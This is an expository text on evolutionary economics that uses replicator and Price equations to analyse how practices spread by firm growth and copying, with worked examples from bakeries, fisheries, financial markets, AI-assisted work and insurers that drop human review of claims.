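Rainer (2014), in *Diffusion Processes in Economic Systems*, separates the two processes more cleanly. In one version of his model, which Haas and Rainer (2014) also published as a working paper, firms reinvest a fixed part of their profits and never change their method. In another, firms never grow, but each firm with the old method looks at one other firm per period and, if that firm uses the new method, switches with a probability that rises with the profit gap. In both versions, the new method spreads along an S-curve,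 and wages rise as it spreads, which reduces the extra profit that drives the process.

Rainer then combines the versions and starts with 100 firms of equal size, four of which use a method that needs 20 percent less labour. By the time the method has taken over, those four firms hold about 40 percent of the market, and firms that copied them hold the rest.

### What an S-curve hides

Only the sum g + c affects the share, so an industry with g = 0.43 and no copying would trace the same curve as one with g = 0.03 and c = 0.40. But in the first industry, the firms that started with the practice would end up with the whole market, while in the second, nearly all users would be former non-users.

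The share that the first users eventually hold therefore reveals how the practice spread. If they grow at the same rate as later users and never abandon the practice, their share q changes at the rate g q (1 − p). Combining this with the equation for p gives

final share of the first users = p_0^(c/(g + c))

For a practice that starts at 1 percent, this share is 100 percent with growth alone, 10 percent if g and c are equal, and 1.4 percent if g is 0.03 and c is 0.40. Rainer's four firms would have finished with 4 percent under copying alone and 100 percent under growth alone. They finished with 40 percent, which implies that growth contributed about 70 percent of the rise in log odds, if the balance between growth and copying stayed constant.

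The exact shape of the curve does not show whether growth or copying produced it either. Metcalfe distinguishes the logistic law, which always holds for market shares, from the familiar logistic curve, which appears only if two technologies compete and the gap between their growth rates is constant. Many real diffusion curves rise fastest before they reach half of their final level. This could happen because the makers of new equipment cannot supply everyone at once, because the technology improves as people use it, or because rival technologies improve too, as sailing ships did after steamships arrived. Each of these can distort a curve produced by growth as easily as one produced by copying.

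Customers can also produce an S-curve. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (Mercure, 2016) models consumers who learn about products from people they know, so that each purchase makes further purchases more likely. A new kind of bread might spread through a town this way even if no bakery copied another, because the bakeries that sold it would grow.

To separate growth from copying, we need yearly records of each firm's size and how much of its output uses the practice. If users start the year with 10 percent of the market, and g = 0.03 and c = 0.40, their faster growth adds about 0.27 percentage points to that share and switching adds about 3.6. A national total would show only the combined rise of nearly 4 points.

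Recording only whether a firm uses a practice would miss much of the practice's spread within the firm. Metcalfe reports that Mansfield examined 30 randomly chosen American railroads that replaced steam engines with diesels. More than 70 percent took over eight years to complete the switch, and 10 percent took more than 14. Counting a railroad as a user from its first diesel engine would have greatly overstated diesel's share of traffic.

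Even good records of switching do not prove that firms copied one another, because the firms might have had the same idea independently or all responded to a fall in the price of equipment. It would be evidence of copying if firms switched sooner when a nearby rival or a shared supplier had already switched. Comparing each firm's growth before and after adoption helps to show whether the first users were already growing faster.

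### Selection, learning and search among AI agents

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how much faster learning can be than selection in a model of lineages of AI agents. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and every agent chooses an action that succeeds in only one of them. Only agents that choose correctly reproduce. A lineage that always made the same choice would eventually die out, so the fastest-growing lineage divides its choices in proportion to how often each state occurs.

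The probability of one state then rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already makes the matching choice 60 percent of the time, while the others still make it 40 percent. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has eliminated 99 percent of the growth loss caused by poor adaptation, and average the count over 200,000 simulated histories.

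| How the population adapts | What happens in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Better-adapted agents multiply faster | 145 |
| With inherited learning | The others also close 10% of their remaining gap | 22 |
| With self-directed search | Before learning, they try one variant that closes a random 0–50% of the gap | 6.2 |

The first result is close to what the S-curve formula gives. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the population's distance from the best behaviour, so 99 percent of it disappears when that distance has shrunk to a tenth of its initial value. Under selection alone, the well-adapted lineage must therefore grow from 0.01 percent to 90 percent of the population. Its advantage raises its log odds by an average of 0.081 per generation, so the formula gives about 141 generations. With learning, the distance shrinks by 10 percent each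 generation and is just under a tenth of its initial value after 22 generations.

Much of the difference comes from the rarity of the well-adapted lineage. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations under selection but would hardly affect the other two times. The ranking also depends on how well the agents learn. Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation, a little less than the assumed 10 percent.

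These agents are not firms, and their generations have no fixed length in years, so the results cannot be used to estimate how long a business practice takes to spread. The agents also learn from their environment rather than from one another, and this learning works even if no agent is well adapted at the start, whereas firms can copy only practices that are already in use.

Lo and Zhao also consider agents that learn and search with a mistaken idea of the best behaviour. If these agents try more variants, they only reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection still favours the lineage that is actually well adapted, but if the mistake is small, the correction can be extremely slow. Copying has a similar danger, because firms can see a rival's recent profits but not its future losses. If a practice raises an insurer's profits in most years but causes a disastrous loss once in twenty years,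 it could spread to half the market in 11 years, before many insurers had suffered such a loss.

### What slows copying

Firms can copy only what they know about. A pioneer may keep a new method secret for a while, and Rainer adds that its rivals may hesitate because they are unsure whether the method is better. He also cites research by Everett Rogers, who found that people mostly exchange information with others like themselves, which keeps some new ideas out of their circle. Because firms in the model meet at random, it overstates how easily methods spread. A practice could be common among city bakeries for years before village bakers heard of it.

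Patents let a pioneer prevent copying even after the method is known. *Analytical Investigation of Innovation Dynamics Considering Stochasticity in the Evaluation of Fitness* notes that patents on leading technologies could therefore slow the rise in average fitness. If copying stops completely, a practice with g = 0.03 again takes 153 years to take over, and its first users keep all the gains.

Cost also affects how fast innovations spread. In Mansfield's study, the profitability of an innovation and the capital it required accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in how fast the 12 innovations spread, although the sample is small. A bakery that has just bought an oven may wait years before replacing it with a better one. Rainer also points to shortages of money and skills, which can stop a firm from switching even after it has decided to. According to Porcile Meirelles, imitation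 takes effort, and firms often make small innovations while adapting what they copy.

Practices that work only together are especially hard to copy. Suppose that a second daily baking is profitable only if the bakery also changes its recipe, staffing, opening hours and deliveries. If a rival has an 80 percent chance of getting each of the five changes right, its chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. That would cut an imitation rate of 0.40 to 0.13 and raise the takeover time from 11 to about 29 years. A rival that managed only four of the changes might conclude that the second baking is unprofitable and give it up.

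## When an advantage depends on how common a practice is

A practice spreads, by growth or by copying, only while it pays, and how much it pays often depends on how many firms already use it. Ash's second daily baking draws evening customers partly because Birch bakes only once. If every bakery in town sold fresh bread at six o'clock, none would gain much from it. Economists and biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness. The growth gap becomes a function of the practice's share, and the replicator equation for two practices becomes

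dp/dt = g(p) p (1 − p)

### An advantage that fades

Suppose that the growth gap for a second baking is g = 0.10 − 0.25p, where p is the practice's share of the market. The first bakeries to try it outgrow the rest by nearly 10 percentage points a year, but the gap shrinks as more bakeries compete for the same evening customers. It reaches zero at p = 0.10/0.25, or 40 percent. The practice gains share below that level and loses share above it, so its share settles at 40 percent and both kinds of bakery survive.

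Starting from 1 percent, the second baking reaches 20 percent after about 40 years and 36 percent after 71. With a constant gap of 10 points, it would have reached 36 percent after 40 years.

Selection can make growth rates equal. Once the market has settled, the two kinds of bakery grow equally fast, even though a bakery that introduced the second baking in a town without evening bread would gain 10 points a year. An economist who compared the two kinds at that stage might wrongly conclude that the second baking has no effect on growth.

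The bakeries may end up no better off, though people who want fresh bread in the evening gain a lasting benefit. If bakeries that bake once always grow by 5 percent, average growth rises to 6 percent when those that bake twice have a fifth of the market, then falls back to 5 percent when they have 40 percent.

### An advantage that grows

Other practices are profitable only when they are common. An insurer that accepts only electronic claim files saves little until most repair garages send them, and garages have little reason to send them for one insurer. Suppose g = −0.05 + 0.25p. The gap is again zero at one share, 20 percent, but now it is negative below that share and positive above it, so 20 percent is a threshold from which the market moves away in both directions.

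If insurers with 15 percent of the market use electronic files, they grow 1.25 points a year more slowly than the others, and their share falls to 5 percent in about 49 years. If they start with 25 percent, they grow 1.25 points faster. They reach half the market in 33 years and 90 percent in another 17.

Growth alone therefore cannot establish this practice from a small start, however much an industry would benefit once it had adopted it. A single insurer with 30 percent of the market could push the practice past the threshold by switching to it. Copying at a steady rate of c = 0.05 would remove the threshold, because g + c would be positive at every share above zero. But firms that copy only profitable practices would not copy this one if its early users were earning less than their rivals.

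### A practice that wins and leaves everyone worse off

Suppose some boats in a fishing ground switch to finer nets. A boat with a fine net always catches more than one without, but fine nets also take young fish, which leaves less for everybody. Let the catch of boats with fine nets grow at 0.08 − 0.10p a year and that of the others at 0.05 − 0.10p, where p is the fine-net boats' share of the total catch. The growth gap is 3 percentage points at every p, so fine nets take over. Average growth is 0.05 − 0.07p, which falls from 5 percent to −2 percent as p rises from 0 to 1.

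This seems to contradict Fisher's principle, but the fitnesses here are not fixed, so the second term introduced earlier, the mean change in the fitnesses themselves, also counts:

dF/dt = Var(f) + Σ s_i df_i/dt = 0.0009 p(1 − p) − 0.003 p(1 − p)

| Share of fine nets | Growth with fine nets | Growth without | Average growth | Yearly change due to selection | Yearly change in the fitnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
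| 0% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 3.25% | +0.017 points | −0.056 points |
| 50% | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | +0.023 points | −0.075 points |
| 75% | 0.5% | −2.5% | −0.25% | +0.017 points | −0.056 points |
| 100% | −2% | −5% | −2% | 0 | 0 |

Selection raises the average at every stage, as Fisher's principle requires, but the loss of fish lowers it more than three times as fast. In the bakery town with constant bread sales, the two effects cancelled. Here the average falls because the loss of fish lowers every boat's growth by 10 points by the time all boats use the practice, while the practice gives its users an advantage of only 3 points.

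Copying the fine nets makes the damage come sooner, and no single boat can escape it by going back to its old net. Once all the others have fine nets, a boat that went back would see its catch shrink by 5 percent a year instead of 2.

### Costly information and cheap imitation

Financial markets provide the classic example of a practice whose advantage fades as it becomes more common. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz 1980) models traders who can pay to learn something about an asset's future return. Informed traders buy when the asset is underpriced, which pushes the price up, and the other traders can then infer part of the information from the price without paying. As more traders become informed, each gains less from paying. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so the uninformed traders can never infer all of the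 information from it.

The market is in equilibrium when both groups expect to do equally well. In the version that Grossman and Stiglitz solve exactly, this happens when

V_U / V_I = e^(2ak)

where V_U and V_I are the variances in the return that uninformed and informed traders still face, a is their aversion to risk and k is the cost of the information. Suppose that information can remove half of the variance in the return, and that the right-hand side equals 1.2. Uninformed traders must then face 20 percent more variance than informed ones, so the price must reveal 80 percent of what the informed traders know. If fewer traders paid, the price would reveal less and paying would become worthwhile again.

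Random changes in supply help informed traders by making it harder for others to infer what they know from the price. If the standard deviation of supply doubles, the share of informed traders also doubles, as long as enough traders are available to become informed, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. If supply is constant, there may be no equilibrium. Information is worth buying when nobody has bought it, but once anyone does, others can infer it from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz used this result to argue against the claim that prices always reflect all available information.

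Decision-making can be the costly practice. *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes a 1980 model by the economist John Conlisk in which one type of agent pays a fixed cost to track changing conditions, while the other follows an out-of-date convention for free. In the model, each type's share depends on how well it did in the previous period.

A simple version shows why neither type need disappear. Suppose that the best price for a loaf drifts up or down at random each month. Optimizers, a fraction q of the bakers, work it out afresh, and imitators charge last month's average price. If v is the average squared monthly change in the best price, the imitators' average squared error is

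v / (1 − (1 − q)²)

When almost everyone optimizes, the convention is only a month out of date and the imitators' error is close to v. When only 10 percent optimize, the error is 5.3v, because the imitators are mostly copying one another's old prices. If working out the best price costs as much as an error of 1.56v, optimizers and imitators do equally well when 40 percent optimize. If the calculation costs a third less, that share rises to 80 percent, and if it costs less than v, everybody optimizes.

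In *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, Sethi and Franke (1995) reached a similar result for producers whose output decisions affect one another. Producers who pay to optimize become more common when optimizing is cheap or conditions are volatile, but those who follow a simple rule generally persist.

*Evolving Rules* cites a 2002 model by Droste and co-authors in which firms compete in pairs and choose among rules according to last period's profits. The share of firms using each rule and the quantities firms produce can keep fluctuating rather than settle down. For example, a bakery that judges a rule by one month's results may adopt it just as too many other bakeries do.

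### Increasing returns and partial adoption

Metcalfe distinguished several kinds of increasing returns and combined Fisher's principle with the Kaldor–Verdoorn principle, by which faster output growth brings faster productivity growth. The source of the returns determines what selection favours. If a bakery's costs fall as it bakes more, a large bakery gains an advantage whatever its practices. If more garages sending electronic files makes the files cheaper for every insurer that uses them, the practice gains an advantage, and there can be a threshold share above which it spreads. If non-users save just as much, the gap in growth between users and non-users does not change.

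*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) applies the threshold idea to doctors using AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes. A doctor can use a scribe just to save time on notes, or can also reorganize appointments around it. Reorganizing is disruptive, and doctors get the full benefit only when enough of their colleagues have reorganized that the clinic's booking system and staff adapt too. In the model, a clinic is stable if all its doctors use scribes only to save time on notes, or if they all reorganize.

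Suppose that half of the collective benefit appears when effective adoption reaches 60 percent, and that a doctor who only saves time counts one fifth as much toward adoption as one who reorganizes. If reorganizing costs a doctor half of the most they could gain from the collective benefit, the tipping point is at 50 percent of doctors. Below it, doctors gradually return to using the scribe only for notes. In Ercole's model, paying doctors a larger share of the collective benefit lowers the tipping point.

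The model may explain why hospitals install AI tools without changing how they work. A simpler explanation is that the tools are not yet good enough to justify the disruption. One could distinguish the two by checking whether reorganizing is more beneficial in clinics where more doctors have already done it.

### Traders who survive without being rational

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) gives conditions under which irrational traders survive, whereas Friedman's argument implies that they lose their money to rational traders and disappear. Disciplined traders profit from the pricing errors of traders who follow hunches and trends, so they do best when such traders are common. Those traders also benefit from disciplined ones, who keep prices closer to assets' true values and make it easier to buy and sell.

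In Zhang's numerical example, the advantage of disciplined trading over trend-following is 0.6 − 1.6x, where x is the share of disciplined traders in the market. The market settles at 37.5 percent disciplined traders from any starting mix. Their costs are 0.4 higher than the trend-followers' costs. If AI removed that extra cost, their share would rise to 62.5 percent. The trend-followers would disappear only if disciplined trading cost at least 0.6 less than trend-following. A tax that raised both groups' costs equally would not change the mix.

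If each type mainly harms the other, the same 37.5 percent can become a threshold, with a different type taking over on each side. Zhang suggests that AI could cause this by leading many traders to use similar models and trade in the same direction. This is possible but less likely than it sounds, because crowding makes disciplined trading less profitable as it spreads, which by itself favours coexistence. A threshold would appear only if crowding hurt trend-followers even more than it hurt the disciplined traders. Zhang has not yet tested the model against data on who trades.

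### AI use and lost skill

In two other models from late 2026, unlike in the examples so far, using a practice can destroy the ability to do without it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy those who do better. Unaided skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because their results become alike.

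Let unaided work by a fully skilled person be worth 1, and AI-assisted work B − Cx, where x is the fraction of people using AI. If reliance on AI eventually destroys all unaided skill and everyone has the average skill, that average settles at 1 − x. The advantage of using AI is then

B − 1 + (1 − C)x

With B = 1.10 and C = 1.25, the advantage is 0.10 − 0.25x, the same formula as for the second baking, and AI use settles at 40 percent. With B = 0.95 and C = 0.75, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.25x, and there is a threshold at 20 percent. The outcome depends on whether crowding or the loss of skill is stronger.

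Where skill loss is stronger, AI use can be hard to reverse. In one example with C = 0.25 and a little random switching, AI use stays low until B rises to about 0.93, then jumps. It drops again only when B falls to about 0.33. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because people who work without AI keep more of their skill than the average person does. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill, and skills changed about as fast as habits, the two thresholds were 0.96 and 0.79.

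They also find, unexpectedly, that making AI output more varied lowers the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changes the point of adoption. Similarity between outputs discourages the use of AI, so reducing it makes going back harder.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) treats losing skill and regaining it as separate processes. Without crowding or random switching, experts adopt AI only if it does better than they do. A population that already relies on AI abandons it only if a lone person who stops using it regains enough skill to attract imitators before switching back. With Lambiotte's standard settings, this requires AI-assisted work to be worth less than 0.32 times as much as an expert's. The threshold rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast, but it does not depend on how fast AI users lose skill.

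Losing skill quickly also lets a short-lived advantage have lasting effects. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte temporarily doubled the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might do. When the increase lasted 15 time units, every population later returned to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

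The outcome also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Two populations with the same AI use and average skill can end up at opposite extremes. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill among people working without AI counted roughly three times as much towards a return as equal skill among AI users, who were gradually losing theirs.

Neither model is fitted to data. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Liu and co-authors in which AI help improved people's results but could make their later unaided work worse. They note that these short experiments do not show that people lose skill permanently. Both models assume that people copy whoever is doing well without asking whether they have the skill to do the same. A company can plan ahead and pay for retraining, which should make returning easier than in these simulations.

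### When could human review keep a stable share?

Let p now be the market share of insurers that settle claims without human approval. For both kinds of insurer to last, each must outgrow the other when it is rare, so g must be positive near p = 0 and negative near p = 1.

Dropping human review could plausibly lose its advantage as more insurers do it. Some customers may pay for a person to look at a complicated claim, such as one for a house fire, and a few insurers with reviewers could serve them profitably. Dishonest claimants who learn to fool one AI system could fool every insurer that uses a similar one. Insurers without reviewers may also depend on those that have them, as imitators depend on optimizers. If their AI systems learn from the decisions of reviewers at other insurers, those systems could fall behind new kinds of fraud once few reviewers remain.

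The harm must fall mainly on the insurers that dropped review. If easy approvals attracted organized fraud that cost all insurers equally, the result would resemble the fishing ground example. Average growth would fall, but insurers with reviewers would still lose share.

The table starts from the fading advantage of the second baking and shows how two changes could affect it. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for insurance.

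| Change | Growth gap | Lasting share with human review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 − 0.25p | 60% |
| Cheaper AI adds 5 points to the gap | 0.15 − 0.25p | 40% |
| Reviewers become harder to hire as fewer insurers train them | 0.10 − 0.15p | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 − 0.15p | 0% |

Either change alone leaves human review with at least a third of the market, but the two together eliminate it. Better AI could also eliminate review on its own by making fewer of the mistakes that reviewers catch. For example, if the gap became 0.10 − 0.10p, review would disappear without AI getting any cheaper.

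Copying can also shift the balance. Insurers without reviewers might report higher profits but grow no faster than those with reviewers, perhaps because their owners withdraw more money. If the higher profits led other insurers to copy them at a steady rate of 0.05, the share with review would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and at 0.15 it would fall to zero.

A small surviving share is also vulnerable to accidents. If only two insurers still employ reviewers, and larger rivals buy both and end the practice, growth cannot bring it back from zero. A new insurer could restart it but would need people who know how to judge a claim. Lambiotte's results suggest that its chances would depend mainly on how quickly it could train them. An insurer that had kept its own reviewers working would not face that delay, even if the skill had become rare elsewhere.

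## Selection inside firms and between firms

Large insurers rarely settle every claim the same way. One office may let AI systems settle claims alone while another keeps its human reviewers, and head office may give one of the two offices more staff each year. Practices therefore compete inside firms as well as between them. A practice's share can rise inside every firm while it falls across the industry.

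### What growth means inside a firm

Offices and teams within a firm compete for budgets, staff and assignments, and their fitness is the rate at which they gain them. As with firms in a market, fitness differs from performance. Harré (2025) notes in *From Firms to Computation* that a team can perform well and still stay small because the firm's structure keeps its methods from spreading. A firm may also limit its use of a very capable AI system because managers worry about losing control.

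Managers do most of the selecting inside firms. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, warns that shifts of labour between plants partly reflect managers' decisions rather than competition. This selection can be fast, since head office can double the size of one office and close another within a year. But it favours offices that do well on whatever managers measure. If head office rewards offices for quick settlements and records fraud losses in another department's accounts, offices without reviewers may grow even if they cost the firm money.

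### Nesting the Price equation

The within-firm effect in the Price equation is the change in each firm's own average. That average is taken over the firm's units, so the same equation can split its change again. Let w_ij be the growth factor of unit i in firm j, z_ij the unit's trait, and w_j and z_j the growth factor and average trait of the whole firm. Then

Δz_j = Cov_j(w_ij/w_j, z_ij) + E_j[(w_ij/w_j) Δz_ij]

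where Cov_j and E_j cover only the units of firm j, weighted by size. Substituting this into the equation for the industry gives

ΔZ = Cov(w_j, z_j)/W + E[Cov_j(w_ij, z_ij)]/W + E[w_ij Δz_ij]/W

The first term is selection between firms, the second is selection among units inside firms, and the third is change inside the units, as when an office drops its reviewers. Lehtonen notes in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that Price produced a multilevel version of the equation. One can repeat the step to divide offices into teams.

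Suppose that two insurers each have 100 equal units, some autonomous and some supervised by people. No unit changes its practice during the year.

| | Units at start | Growth factor | Units at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, autonomous | 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
| Firm A, supervised | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Firm B, autonomous | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Firm B, supervised | 80 | 1.4 | 112 |

Autonomous units outgrow supervised ones by 10 percentage points in both firms. Yet their share of the industry falls from 100 in 200, or 50 percent, to 110 in 240, or 45.8 percent. Firm A's overall growth factor is 0.98, firm B's is 1.42 and the industry's is 1.2, so selection between firms contributes, in percentage points,

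[0.5 × (0.98 − 1.2) × (80 − 50) + 0.5 × (1.42 − 1.2) × (20 − 50)] / 1.2 = −5.5

The autonomous share rises from 80 to 81.6 percent in firm A and from 20 to 21.1 percent in firm B. Weighted by the firms' final sizes, these gains add 1.3 points to the industry-wide share. The industry-wide share still falls even though the share rises within each firm, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

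### What would reverse the outcome

Let h be the lead of autonomous over supervised units inside each firm, d the lead of firm B over firm A for units of the same kind, and D the difference between the firms' autonomous fractions. With two equal firms and a practice that starts at 50 percent, the practice gains share if

h > D × d

Here D is 0.6 and d is 50 points, so h would have to exceed 30 points for the practice to gain, but it is only 10. At that value of h, the practice would gain if firm B's lead were below about 17 points, or if the firms' mixes were closer together than 60 and 40 percent. If firm B copied the practice in just 10 of its 112 supervised units, the autonomous share would also return to 50 percent.

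The outcome can also reverse over time. If all four growth factors stayed the same, the autonomous share would fall to 33 percent in year 7, then recover and pass 50 percent in year 21. By then firm B would make up nearly the whole industry, so selection between firms would have almost no effect, but firm B's autonomous units would still be outgrowing its supervised ones.

This recovery depends on why firm B grows faster. If firm B has better locations, its lead will last as its mix changes. If customers choose it because people check most of its claims, its lead will shrink as autonomous units spread inside it. The four growth factors are the same in both cases, so the nested equation gives −5.5 points for both.

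### Industries and firms in Denmark

Records of how teams grow inside firms are rare, but the nested equation works equally well with industries as the outer level and firms as the inner one. Holm applied it this way to value added per full-time worker at Danish private firms with at least eight such workers, weighting firms by employment. The data for the two periods come from different databases, which Holm analysed separately. The table gives contributions to productivity growth in percentage points.

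| | 1992–99, one level | 1992–99, two levels | 2000–10, one level | 2000–10, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection between industries | | −0.8 | | 3.3 |
| Selection between firms | 1.8 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Change inside firms | −0.2 | −0.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Entry and exit | 1.8 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Total growth | 3.4 | 3.4 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

The one-level version compares every firm with the economy-wide average productivity. Retailing needs a lot of labour, so even an excellent shop chain may fall below that average, and its growth then counts as selection for low productivity. In the 1990s, labour moved towards industries with low productivity, which hid some of the selection between firms. Between 2000 and 2010, the shift between industries favoured productive ones, partly because furniture making declined and drug manufacturing grew. The one-level version counted that shift as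 selection between firms, and so overstated such selection by two-thirds.

Foster and colleagues avoided this bias in their American data by analysing each industry separately, but their averages leave out shifts between industries. In Holm's corrected figures, selection between firms contributed about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth in the first period and 0.5 in the second. These contributions are modest, but they are a larger share of total growth than most earlier studies found.

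The length of the interval matters even more than the number of levels. For 2000 to 2008, one eight-year comparison puts selection between firms at 4.8 points, while eight yearly comparisons add up to 17.2. Change inside firms falls from 4.9 points to −3.7. Holm attributes this to a firm's productivity at the start of a long period being a poor guide to its growth years later. Temporary swings in productivity probably also inflate the yearly selection figures. A firm with one unusually good year looks productive, hires more people and then falls back, which appears in the equation as selection followed by decline inside the firm.

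Holm also shows that selection can be strong even when productivity barely predicts growth. Between 2007 and 2010, the correlation between firms' initial productivity and their growth was only 0.03, yet one-level selection accounted for 83 percent of the rise in average productivity. Firms differed so widely in productivity that even this weak correlation was enough to raise the average.

### Groups that have no effect

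The nested equation can be applied to any grouping, however arbitrary. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, argues that it can therefore indicate selection between groups that have no influence on their members. In his example, taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober, taller animals have more offspring whatever group they live in. Groups with many tall members then have more offspring on average, and the equation attributes part of the rise in average height to group selection.

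The same thing can happen with firms. Suppose autonomous units have a growth factor of 1.2 and supervised ones 1.0, whichever firm they belong to. With the same starting mixes as before, the autonomous share rises by 4.5 percentage points, of which 1.6 count as selection between firms in the Price equation. That portion depends only on how the units are grouped. It would be almost zero if the same units were grouped at random, and the full 4.5 points if they were grouped by practice.

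In 1987, the biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed a remedy from the social sciences called contextual analysis. It predicts each unit's growth from both its own practice and its firm's mix:

w_ij = constant + β_1 z_ij + β_2 z_j + error

The change due to selection is then

[β_1 Var(z_ij) + β_2 Var(z_j)] / W

The firm matters only if β_2 differs from zero, that is, if the firm's mix helps predict a unit's growth once we know the unit's own practice. When growth depends only on the unit's practice, β_2 is zero and contextual analysis correctly assigns all 4.5 points to the units.

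In the original example, β_1 is 0.1 and β_2 is −0.5/0.6, or −0.83. Contextual analysis gives −6.25 points for the firm's mix and +2.1 for the unit's practice, compared with −5.5 and +1.3 from the nested equation. By both methods, the firms' different growth rates outweighed the advantage of autonomous units. But with only two firms, β_2 reflects every difference between them, including their locations, so it does not show that supervision helped firm B to grow.

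Contextual analysis has its own problem with what biologists call soft selection. Suppose each firm has a fixed budget for 100 units, and autonomous units get a larger part of it. In firm A the growth factors are 1.02 for autonomous units and 0.92 for supervised ones, and in firm B they are 1.08 and 0.98. Both firms stay the same size, while the autonomous share rises by 1.6 points. The nested equation assigns all of this rise to selection inside firms. Contextual analysis splits it into +2.5 points for the unit's practice and −0.9 for the firm's mix, and counts the second term as selection between firms even though neither firm changed size.

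Okasha prefers contextual analysis on balance. But Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue convincingly that neither method is right in general, because each assumes a different cause. The nested equation assumes that a unit's practice helps it compete against others in the same firm. Contextual analysis assumes that the practice has the same direct effect in every firm. The nested equation is therefore better when head office divides a fixed budget, and contextual analysis is better when each unit grows on its own earnings.

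Growth statistics alone cannot show which assumption holds, so Thies and Watson suggest an experiment. Aggressive male water striders mate more often, but females leave patches of water where many males are aggressive. A researcher could stop females from leaving and check whether a male's success still depends on how aggressive its neighbours are. If it does, the males are competing within the patch and the nested equation applies. For insurers, a researcher could give each firm a fixed number of new customers and check whether an autonomous unit still grows more slowly when more of the firm's other units are autonomous.

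### Competition between firms and trust among workers

Selection between groups can favour practices that disadvantage the individuals who follow them, such as helping a colleague whose results will then look better than their own. The theory of cultural group selection holds that human cooperation spread this way, because groups with cooperative norms grew faster or attracted imitators and newcomers. The theory predicts more cooperation where competition between groups is stronger.

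Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested this prediction in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), treating firms as the groups. They measured cooperation indirectly, by asking people whether others can generally be trusted. Among 614 American workers, trust was higher in more competitive industries. When the 50 largest firms' share of an industry's sales was 10 percentage points lower, workers were 1.9 points more likely to express trust.

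Because trusting people might prefer certain industries, Francois and colleagues also used changes in American banking law. From the 1970s, states lifted restrictions on banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led to more new firms. Trust began to rise about four years after a state's reform. Prosocial World (2021) describes the effect as a rise in the share of people expressing trust from 50 percent to at least 62 percent after about a decade. In German data that followed the same workers from 2003 to 2013, trust rose among those who moved to more competitive industries and fell among those who moved to less competitive ones.

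A laboratory experiment in Paris examined how this might happen. In each of 19 rounds, two strangers received 10 euros each and chose how much to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so a player got back 75 cents of each euro contributed. Under these rules, the median contribution fell from about 2 euros to less than 1. Other participants received their share of the pool only if their pair contributed at least as much as a rival pair, and their median contribution stayed above 6 euros for most of the game. Afterwards, 67 percent of them expressed trust, compared with 51 percent of those who played without competition. Generous rivals raised trust as much as generous partners did, although rivals' contributions could cost a player money. This suggests that players were learning what to expect of people in general.

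These results show that competition between groups can make people more trusting and cooperative, but they do not show selection between firms. No pair in the experiment grew or disappeared, and the rules changed which choices were profitable. The German workers changed their views after changing jobs, which belongs to the third term of the nested equation, change inside the units. Showing selection would require evidence that firms with more trusting workers grow faster.

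In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game. Competing against members of their own group made players less trustworthy than competition between groups or no competition, though it also made them more willing to trust others. A firm that ranks its teams against one another could therefore weaken the cooperation that helps it compete with other firms.

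### Multilevel selection and AI governance

Harré proposes using multilevel selection to design rules for firms in which people work alongside AI systems. His version of the Price equation has one term for selection between groups, one for selection among people within groups and one for selection among AI systems within groups. Cross terms cover how people's success relates to the performance of the AI systems they work with, and how the AI systems' success relates to the performance of those people. A person's success might mean promotion or a larger budget, while an AI system's might mean wider use or more computing power.

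This extended equation omits selection between people and AI systems as types, so it is not an identity. Suppose a single group starts with equal numbers of both. The people all perform at 8 and keep their numbers, while the AI systems all perform at 10 and double theirs. Average performance rises from 9 to 9.33. But every term in Harré's equation is zero, because there is only one group and no variation within either type. Treating people and AI systems as two subgroups and nesting the Price equation once more would fix this.

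Harré proposes that rules can bring what benefits an individual closer to what benefits the group. He draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified principles behind lasting arrangements for sharing resources such as fisheries. These principles include monitoring, a say for the people the rules affect, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Harré illustrates these penalties with the prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying a partner always saves a player one year in jail. If each earlier betrayal adds 0.4 years to the penalty for the next, then after three offences the extra penalty is 1.2 years, which is more than the year that betrayal saves.

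Rule sets then compete according to the replicator equation. The fitness of a rule set is its benefit minus the cost of monitoring and enforcing it. An approval rule can therefore spread if it prevents losses larger than its cost and the firm itself would bear those losses. If customers or other firms would bear them, fitness still includes the rule's cost but excludes much of its benefit.

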